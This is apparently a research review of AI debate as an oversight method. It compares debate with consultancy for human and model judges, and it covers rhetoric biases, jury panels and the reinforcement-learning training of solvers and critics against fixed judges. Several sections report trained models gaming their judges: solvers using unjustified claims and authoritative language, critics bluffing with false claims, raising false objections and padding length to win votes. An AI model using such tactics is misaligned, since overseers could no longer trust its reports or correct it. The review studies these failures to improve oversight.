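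Judges were much less likely to abandon a correct answer when they heard a debate than when a lone consultant argued against it. Among judges with mainstream views who began with the right answer, about 60% gave it up after hearing such a consultant. Only about 13% did so in debates, where one speaker always argued for the wrong answer. (The 13% is the 8.6% of sessions in which judges went from right to wrong, divided by the 64.2% in which they began right.) The experiment can't show whether the opposing speaker's specific objections protected these judges or whether hearing any second opinion would have been enough.

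For judges with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy. For sceptical judges the gap was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate may particularly help people with mainstream views, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.13) in a model that accounted for repeated sessions by the same person.

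Debate also made the judges' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The Brier score measures this by averaging the squared gap between each stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, where they heard only one speaker. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

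Carro and colleagues tested people on less familiar subjects. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the opposing statements in three turns of at most 100 words each. About half the judges started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy, so earlier sessions could not affect later ones.

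Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = 0.028). After consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. Each comparison covers judges before and after a single procedure, so a gain in one group doesn't establish that debate works better than consultancy. The published percentages correspond to about 92 judges for debate and 80 for consultancy, and with groups of that size, the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be chance.

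Judges' accuracy started at only 41.3%, so guessing at random would have raised it to about 50%. The debates corrected more false answers than they created, but a final accuracy of 57.6% among 92 people isn't clearly better than guessing. Rahman and colleagues' judges started and finished with higher accuracy, perhaps because their debaters could draw on scientific papers.

Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related statement that the debate hadn't discussed. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% on the related statement afterwards. Judges who answered the original question had almost the same final accuracy, but the researchers could not rule out chance here either.

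People who were very sure of their verdict after a debate were right more often. In a pooled sample that included judges who later discussed the case in groups, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 75.0% for judgements made with a reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100. 27.6% of judgements met that threshold. A supervisor could act on these confident judgements and send the rest for further checks, though one in four of the confident ones would still be wrong.

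### Checked quotations and debates without them

Judges in the experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) hadn't seen the story, but verified quotations let them check some of the debaters' factual claims about it. A genuine quotation can still mislead. Suppose the lighthouse keeper's log in the earlier example reads, "Filled the lamp at eleven, as the inspector told me to write." A debater could quote only the first five words, and the software would still mark them as genuine. The opponent can then quote the rest of the sentence with the same mark. This is a much stronger reply than "That's misleading", because the judge doesn't have to choose between one debater's word and the other's.

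In the study by Michael and colleagues, human judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after consultancy. In the study by Khan and colleagues, human judges were right 88% of the time and model judges 76% after debates between language models, compared with 60% and 48% without help. Neither study isolated the effect of bare assertion, because debaters mixed unsupported claims with quotations and arguments.

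Some of that success came from the debaters' access to the text. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that the debaters helped partly by finding evidence. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge could see everything the debaters could.

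Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no hidden text to quote from, and their results for model judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but made no clear difference to GPT-4o or two Gemini models. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The small model Gemma-3-4B got 72.3% of its first answers right, but only 47.5% after a stronger model defended each side.

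The researchers suggest that most of these judges already knew the relevant facts from their training data, so they had little to learn from a debate. Judges who can't see a story start out nearly guessing and can gain much more from quotations.

They also instructed some model judges to adopt a true or false belief about the general topic. When Claude Sonnet 4 had a true belief, consultancy (one speaker) lowered its accuracy from 92% to 75%, while debate (two opposing speakers) raised it slightly from 91.4% to 93.4%. When it had a false belief, consultancy raised its accuracy from 11% to 21%, but debate lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1%. A lone speaker could therefore move this judge toward or away from the correct answer, but in debate it mostly sided with the speaker who agreed with its assigned belief.

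In such a debate, an assertion succeeds because the judge already agrees with it. However, the instructions asked the model both to answer from its assigned perspective and to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough, so some of its apparent resistance to argument may come from following the first instruction. Other models behaved differently. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% when it had a false belief.

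Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, judged debates in two studies. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 debates, it scored 70.7%, 19 points higher than after consultancy. In Carro and colleagues' debates, it did no better after the debate than before it. These results don't conflict, because the studies use different baselines, but they show how much the measured value of debate depends on what the debaters know and what the judge would have done otherwise.

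### Checking a critic's claim or repeating it

A judge who can see all the evidence can check a claim instead of trusting it, but doesn't always do so. Elasky and colleagues studied 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles whose answers software could check. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution, and another critiqued it and could agree or disagree. A weaker model acted as the judge. It saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, then ruled on whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the judge heard only the proposer.

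The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. They also read the judges' written reasoning to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem independently.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
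| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge kept checking. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less often once a critic had spoken. Because both conditions failed in the same pairings, the experiment can't show which mattered more. The researchers also acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

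When the gpt-oss judge heard a critic, it started granting claims on the critic's word. Its rate of checking fell from 82% to 31%, yet its verdicts were about as accurate as before. The critic was roughly as reliable as the judge, so relying on it did little harm. These critics chose which side to take and had no reward for misleading anyone. A judge with the same habit would be much easier for a dishonest critic to fool, although the experiment didn't include dishonest critics.

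Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's opening speech produced nearly all of the benefit. In the three successful pairings, adding rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. Critics gave the judges something definite to test, such as an input that would make a program fail or an example that didn't fit a puzzle's proposed rule, so the result doesn't show that a bare objection is enough.

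A second speaker doesn't help merely by adding more argument. The researchers gave the judge two consultants, who each defended a solution without seeing the other's work or being asked to find faults in it. Compared with one consultant, this made no clear difference for the larger Qwen judge and lowered the smaller one's macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

Telling a judge to be suspicious can also backfire. The original instructions for the coding judge warned that the proposer's defence was biased and required the judge to work through an example. Some judges responded by inventing counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes, and rejected solutions that both debaters had correctly endorsed. When the researchers removed the warnings and related instructions, Qwen3.5-35B's score rose from 0.692 to 0.774 in consultancy and from 0.833 to 0.847 in debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy for this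 pairing therefore fell by about half, to 7.3 points.

A stronger judge further narrowed the gap between debate and consultancy. With the original instructions, replacing Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3.5-122B raised the consultancy score to 0.805 but left the debate score almost unchanged at 0.837. The larger model could find more of the errors itself and needed the critic less.

In Rahman and colleagues' study, the debaters had access to scientific sources that the judges lacked, while here they were better at checking a solution that everyone could see. Carro and colleagues' strongest model judges had the facts and most of the skill, which may be why debate helped them little. The weakest lacked both, so debate could have helped them more, but they couldn't reliably tell which debater to follow.

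### When presentation changes the verdict

Even a judge who hears both sides can respond to how they argue. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* describes an experiment with four detective stories. One language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each described the scene, argued its case and gave a rebuttal, with instructions not to invent facts. The human judges had not read the stories.

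The researchers rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals using one of four kinds of rhetoric: emphasis on early information, extra length, flawed reasoning or technical language. In some debates they rewrote the side accusing the culprit, and in others the side accusing the innocent suspect. Each of 369 people then judged one of 68 debates, 64 altered and 4 unaltered.

The rhetoric moved verdicts towards the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Judges chose the first speaker 67% of the time when that speaker used the rhetoric and 50% of the time when the second speaker did. The average shift is about half of this 17-point gap because the gap combines the effect of helping the first speaker with the effect of helping the second.

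This figure measures the effect of rhetoric chosen because it swayed language models, so it doesn't estimate how much ordinary rhetoric affects a debate. Before recruiting people, the researchers tested every altered debate on six models. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. The experiment shows that people are susceptible to rhetoric chosen this way, but not how often a debater would come up with it unprompted.

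None of the four kinds of rhetoric had a statistically significant effect by itself. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for flawed reasoning to 11.1 points for length, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The longer speeches also contained an additional supporting reason, so the estimate for length doesn't measure the effect of length alone.

The flawed reasoning included seven fallacies, among them begging the question, where an argument assumes the point it is supposed to prove. For example, "He must be guilty, because he is the one who did it" is a bare assertion in the form of an argument. But the published analysis gives one estimate for all seven fallacies together, with a confidence interval from −3.9 to 18.0 points, so it can't show whether judges let this kind of assertion pass.

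Overall, judges were only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. They were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that accuser spoke second. The researchers interpret this as a large advantage for the first speaker. However, the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and always spoke second in the other two, so the gap could partly reflect differences in how hard the stories were.

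Judges who noticed the rhetoric seemed to resist it. Of the 88 people who correctly identified which side had used it, 48% voted for that side, compared with 63% of the other judges. But the judges answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have called a speaker biased because they had already decided against that speaker.

Among the 242 judges who explained their decisions, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This might mean that judges should focus on what was found at the scene rather than on a debater's account of motive and opportunity. But the physical evidence may only have happened to point to the culprit in these four stories, and the judges still had to rely on the debaters' descriptions of it.

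### Several judges

To test the theoretical case for juries, Carro and colleagues combined verdicts from people who had judged the same kind of debate. Group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% afterwards under a simple majority vote, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when each vote was weighted by the judge's stated confidence. With weighting, for example, one judge with confidence of 90 outvotes two who favour the other answer with confidence of 30 and 40.

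The researchers formed these groups from judgements they had already collected, so the results aren't independent evidence that debate works. The percentages correspond to 72 groups. Weighting votes by confidence gave two more correct groups than a simple majority, both before and after the debates, which is weak evidence that confidence improves the vote. Under either rule, the number of correct groups rose by 14 after the debates.

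Discussing the case in groups of two to four didn't improve the human judges' individual accuracy, which was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion. When one person instead deliberated with two language models that argued for opposite answers, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

Discussion between copies of the same model created pressure to agree. Carro and colleagues assembled panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and assigned a false belief to either a majority or a minority of each panel. After a debate, the copies exchanged arguments and voted again. Those in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, these rates were 53.8% and 5.1%, and group accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

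Minority judges gave up correct answers more often than they adopted them. In panels of three, those with the true belief abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while those with the false belief moved to the correct answer 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The judges exchanged reasons as well as votes, so this isn't a test of assertion alone. But a judge who changes sides mainly because most of the panel disagrees is responding more to how many judges assert a claim than to their reasons for it.

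Panels that mixed different models did better than uniform panels. In mixed panels of seven, judges in the minority corrected a wrong answer 27.8% of the time and abandoned a right one 11.1% of the time. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Panels of three showed a similar pattern, but the difference from the uniform panels could be due to chance. Each judge in the mixed panels also had a different demographic persona, so the improvement may come from the mix of models, the personas or both.

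## What debaters learn when trained against a fixed judge

The debaters in these experiments had no chance to learn what a particular judge would accept, but reinforcement learning provides that chance. A model produces many answers, the judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more common. If the model occasionally makes unsupported claims and earns a reward when the judge accepts them, it can learn to exploit this weakness without planning to.

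### How a rare weakness becomes a habit

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of a judge's weaknesses a model would exploit first. Before training, they measured how often the model produced each of 14 kinds of worthless answer and how often the judge accepted it. They call the product of these two rates exposure. Suppose a model gives 256 answers per training step. If 2% of them follow a pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time, the pattern earns about three rewards per step. A pattern that appears in only 0.1% of answers earns about one reward every four steps, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time.

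In the 12 main runs where the model exploited the judge, it always started with the pattern that had the highest exposure. That pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs. In the main runs, the model never exploited a pattern that initially earned fewer than about two rewards per step. Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns through fine-tuning, because their small model produced them only 19 times in 174,760 answers. A flaw in the judge may therefore do no harm in a short training run if the model rarely produces answers that exploit it. This doesn't apply to bare assertion, because it is part of ordinary argument and any debater will produce plenty of it.

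The model exploited the judge only on hard problems because of how training scores answers. Each answer is scored relative to a group of answers to the same problem. In a group of eight, an answer scores about 2.5 if it is the only one the judge accepts, but about 0.5 if the judge accepts six. On a hard problem most honest attempts fail, so an answer that fools the judge may be the only one accepted, and training then reinforces it strongly.

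In the Google DeepMind experiment described below, Kenton and colleagues found that learning to convince a judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them. They suggest this is because a judge makes much the same mistakes on every question, while mathematical skill is more specific to the question.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far a judge's verdicts can diverge from the truth. A small model answered school mathematics problems in a format that left little room for reasoning, judged its own answers, and trained on those verdicts. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. Models from other developers also accepted the new errors. A panel that accepted an answer only when three different models agreed let through 55% of the wrong ones, up from 44% before training. This is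 evidence against relying on a varied jury to protect against a trained debater.

Zhou also found that telling the judge to rework each problem still left it accepting 72% of wrong answers, but making it commit to its own answer before using the one under review cut this to about 1%. This remedy depends on the judge being able to solve the problems, and Zhou's judge could solve roughly 93% of those in question. A judge that can't check the claims it rules on has no reliable answer of its own to commit to.

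### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

In early experiments, researchers trained debaters to see whether the judge's verdicts would improve. A 2023 project by Radhakrishnan found no significant gain. Arnesen and colleagues reported the first significant gain in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Their debaters argued for assigned answers to questions about stories, and half of those answers were wrong.

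Kenton and colleagues (2026) asked instead whether debate improves the solutions themselves. In the set-up described earlier, one Gemini model plays both the solver and the critic, and the two roles split the reward according to a fixed judge's eight votes. Both reason in private, so the judge sees only their finished text. The problems resemble those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The researchers used the known answers only to measure the results, not in debate training.

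The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon surpassed it. This setup imitates a plausible future in which one generation of AI systems supplies the rewards for training the next.

The researchers compared debate with two ways of training a solver without a critic. One used the same judge to reward the solver. The other used the true answers, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

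| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, lone solver | 72.6% |
| Judge, solver and critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the lone solver and training on true answers. That is a gain of only two percentage points, based on four debate runs, three lone-solver runs and one run with true answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they say this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

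The researchers also needed the true answers to find each peak. A developer without them would not know when to stop training, so accuracy after the peak matters more than the peak itself. The lone solver's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, but with a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak.

The researchers tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated to it. Suppose a solver gets 70 problems right and 30 wrong. If the judge accepts 63 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones, the coefficient is 0.61. If the solver becomes more persuasive and the judge accepts 68 right answers and 27 wrong ones, the solver's reward rises from 0.72 to 0.95, but the coefficient falls to 0.15.

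The judge's coefficient fell steadily without a critic but held for much longer with one. Without a critic, the solver came to rely on shortcuts, authoritative language and unjustified claims. One tactic that had nothing to do with mathematics appeared in about 90% of its answers when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge itself hadn't changed, but the solver had learned to write in a way that brought out its least careful behaviour.

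These observations come from a partly automated reading of transcripts, and the solver used several tactics at once. They don't show how often a bare assertion alone would have won.

In debate, the solver still took shortcuts but no longer showed the other habits. The critic learned to point out the solver's skipped steps and unjustified claims, and these objections convinced the judge. They are equivalent to asking "why?" in a persuasion dialogue. They made unsupported claims riskier for the solver, even though the judge was supposed to rule only on the final answer.

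The runs also give some evidence on the cycle between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues feared. Kenton and colleagues matched each version of the solver against critics from slightly earlier and later in training and found no clear cycling. These matches wouldn't reveal a slower cycle, because the versions were never far apart in training.

### A written rule against unproved results

The judge's instructions forbid one kind of bare assertion. A solution can use standard definitions and well-known facts from a typical undergraduate mathematics degree without proving them, but it must include a complete proof of any more advanced result it relies on, such as a theorem from a research paper. Otherwise the judge has to mark the solution wrong. The judge decides which results count as advanced, and the instructions warn that the solver might cite results that don't exist.

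Suppose a solver writes, "By a known theorem, no such number exceeds 42," and gives no proof. Under this rule, the solver loses the debate even if the critic says nothing, whereas default acceptance would let the claim stand until the critic challenged it. The judge only needs to know whether a proof is there, not whether the theorem is real.

The rule was not enough by itself. The lone solver's judge also had it and still came to accept unjustified claims. This may be partly because the rule covers only results from outside the solution. A solver who writes "the minimum clearly occurs when all three are equal" cites no outside result, so the rule doesn't tell the judge whether the step needs an argument. Kenton and colleagues did not train a model without the rule, so it is unknown how much the rule helped.

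A strict requirement for proof also conflicts with the judge's main instruction, which is to decide only whether the final answer is correct. A solver who cites a real theorem without proof and gets the right answer should win under the main instruction but lose under the proof requirement. If the judge follows the proof requirement, its verdict counts as an error. The requirement makes the judge harder to fool, but it also leads the judge to reject some correct answers.

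The rule applies only to the solver. The instructions tell the judge to assess the critic's objections carefully, because the critic has to look for flaws even in a correct solution. But they don't say that an unsupported objection fails.

### Why the critic stops conceding

One set of instructions described the critic as an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth and who should confirm correct solutions. Another told it to make the strongest case against the solver. After training, critics behaved the same way under both sets of instructions. Early in training they often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end they rarely did.

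This reward gives the critic no reason to concede. Suppose a correct solution would win seven of the judge's eight votes if the critic conceded, leaving the critic a reward of one eighth. A false objection that changes two votes raises the reward to three eighths, and one that changes none leaves it at one eighth. Demski's scheme penalised a debater for a refuted objection, so conceding could sometimes be the better choice, but this reward has no such penalty. The researchers also tried allowing draws in preliminary experiments, but those runs did no better than a lone solver.

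A critic that objects to everything also makes its objections less informative. In the dispute over 1,024 numbers, the judge could learn something from which half of the list Bob left unchallenged. By the end of this training, the judge could infer almost nothing about whether a solution was wrong from the fact that the critic objected, and only the objection's content could help. Some of the critic's objections were quibbles about the problem's wording, which occasionally won a few votes but seldom a majority.

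Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, and they compare it to a defence attorney who argues a client's case whether or not the client is guilty. Developers would discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer, so they mostly don't care whether the critic is honest, as long as the solver improves. By this standard, a false objection that fools the judge is harmful only if it spoils the solver's training.

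A critic trained against a fixed judge can learn to exploit the judge's tendency to favour longer arguments. When critiques had no length limit, the critic wrote more and more and won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. If the critic wins every time, a correct solution gets no more reward than a wrong one, so the solver has nothing to learn from.

The remedy was to limit critiques and rebuttals, but not the solver's original solution, to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a growing penalty for exceeding the limit. Training stayed stable at all three limits, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Kenton and colleagues say that without a restriction like this, hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training.

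A short word limit also restricts honest explanation more than bare assertion, because a debater can assert in one sentence that a solution contains a fatal error but may need several hundred words to explain a subtle one. The limit helped here because this judge was swayed by length. A judge easily impressed by short, confident statements would need a different remedy.

### Bluffs and rebuttals

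The researchers tested how a less capable judge would cope by stopping the judge from reasoning before it voted and limiting its written verdict to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs, confident but false claims about the contents of the question or the solver's solution. These easily swayed the judge, although most would have been simple to check against the question and solution in front of it.

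Giving the solver a rebuttal let it answer false claims about its own solution, and the judge went back to discussing mathematical details. Judge reliability and accuracy were both highest when the judge read a solution, a critique and a rebuttal, lower without the rebuttal, and lowest with a lone solver. Training against the weakened judge with a rebuttal produced a solver almost as accurate as training against the normal judge without one.

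The rebuttals were not especially good arguments. The solver used emphatic formatting and accused the critic of misconduct, so the improvement doesn't show that the debaters had become more honest. In preliminary experiments with the normal judge, adding a rebuttal didn't help, because the judge was already performing well.

The weakened judge was both worse in absolute terms and further behind the debaters, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two by training two small models against judges of different sizes, without critics. How deeply a model fooled its judge depended on how well that judge could tell right answers from wrong ones at the start. The gap between model and judge predicted this less well, and two planned comparisons went against the gap explanation. But Wang had only 12 pairings,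 too few to rule out an effect of the gap, and only one judge was smaller than the model it judged.

If the judge's own ability matters most, developers could use the best judge available and worry less about how far ahead the debaters are. That would help while better judges exist, but it would help less with a human judge, whose ability developers can't simply upgrade.

### Persuading the judge of something true

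A critic may bluff because it can't tell which solutions are wrong. To test this, Kenton and colleagues kept the solver fixed and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when they rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict.

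The second task required the critic to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy for the critic to learn from, or that the judge's initial judgment may have been too hard to change, but they did not determine which.

The critic could learn to recognise the truth faster than it learns to persuade the judge of it. This limits how far debate can correct a judge. The judge may not follow the reasoning behind a true objection, whereas a false objection can take whatever form the judge finds most persuasive. A judge who habitually ignores bare assertions may avoid being fooled by some bluffs, but may also ignore good explanations.

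### Why another team's judge did worse

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on competition mathematics. With a weak judge, the solver became more accurate than a lone solver trained by the same judge, though less accurate than one trained on true answers. But the critic learned to condemn solutions harshly whether or not they contained an error, and the judge rejected correct solutions increasingly often.

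The solver could improve while the judge got worse because it would still have a reason to be right. Suppose harsh criticism lowers the judge's acceptance of correct solutions from 90% to 40%, and of wrong solutions from 50% to 10%. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but they still earn four times as much as wrong ones. The solver loses this incentive only if the critic wins almost every time, as it did in the DeepMind runs without word limits.

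Kenton and colleagues say a key difference is how capable each model was before training. The model that Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of its problems and judge most solutions correctly. Kenton's team thinks this led Wells's team to handicap it by capping its reasoning at 768 tokens, roughly 500 to 600 words. The model that Kenton's team used had room to improve as both solver and critic.

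Elasky and colleagues' results give this explanation some independent support. They found that debate helped only when the critic could classify answers better than the judge could alone. A critic with nothing true to add can increase its reward only by becoming more persuasive, for example by raising false objections.

But several results count against a lack of room to improve as the main cause. The DeepMind critics also overwhelmed the judge when they had no word limit, on problems that left plenty of room to learn, and they fooled the weakened judge by bluffing even with a limit. Wells and colleagues also tried a stronger judge, whose verdicts were nearly perfect at first. False objections spread more slowly with this judge than with the weak one, though they should have spread fastest with it if a lack of room to improve were the main cause.

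Critique length is at least as plausible a cause. Wells and colleagues allowed critiques several times longer than DeepMind's 150-word maximum, but they instead blame the critic's one-sided reward and the fact that it spoke last. DeepMind's main version had both features, so those can't explain why its judge held up better, though they may explain why critics in both studies made false objections. Testing short and long critiques on both easy and hard problems would separate the effect of length from that of the starting point.

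### Choosing the best of many arguments

The two training studies are based on the assumption that the critic should improve along with the solver. Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, tested this in 2026 using best-of-n, a substitute for training that takes less compute. It generates many responses and keeps the one the judge scores highest. They generated 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model acting as the judge scored every pair. They imitated a trained critic by favouring the critiques that lowered the judge's score most, and a trained solver by favouring the solutions that scored best after criticism.

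Choosing solutions to programming problems by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped on visual puzzles but lowered accuracy on formal mathematical proofs. In all three cases, choosing the most effective critiques over ordinary ones made no measurable difference.

This seems to contradict the DeepMind study, in which preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than a lone solver, and the researchers concluded that training the critic was essential. The length of training may explain the difference. A solver trained for many steps against a fixed critic can learn which errors the critic misses, while choosing among ten or twenty answers applies much less optimization pressure. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that a stronger critic might matter only once that pressure is higher.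 Its method also treats each question separately, so it can't detect the general habits that training rewards across many questions. With 28 questions, its main experiment could also have missed a small benefit.

Better critiques did help on some programming problems, mainly when the critic found an input that made the program fail. One published example concerns a random walk. In its simplest version, a walker starts in the middle of a row of three points and moves at random to a neighbouring point at each step. The program has to calculate the average number of steps needed to visit both ends. It gives 6, but the correct answer is 5, because the walker reaches one end in a single step and then needs four more on average to reach the other.

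In the weaker critique, the critic also calculated 6, concluded that the program had got this case right, and then asserted without proof that the formula must fail somewhere. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In the stronger critique, the critic stated that the true answer was 4 and called this a definitive counterexample, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents the stronger critique as a successful counterexample. The program was indeed incorrect, but the critic's answer of 4 was also wrong.
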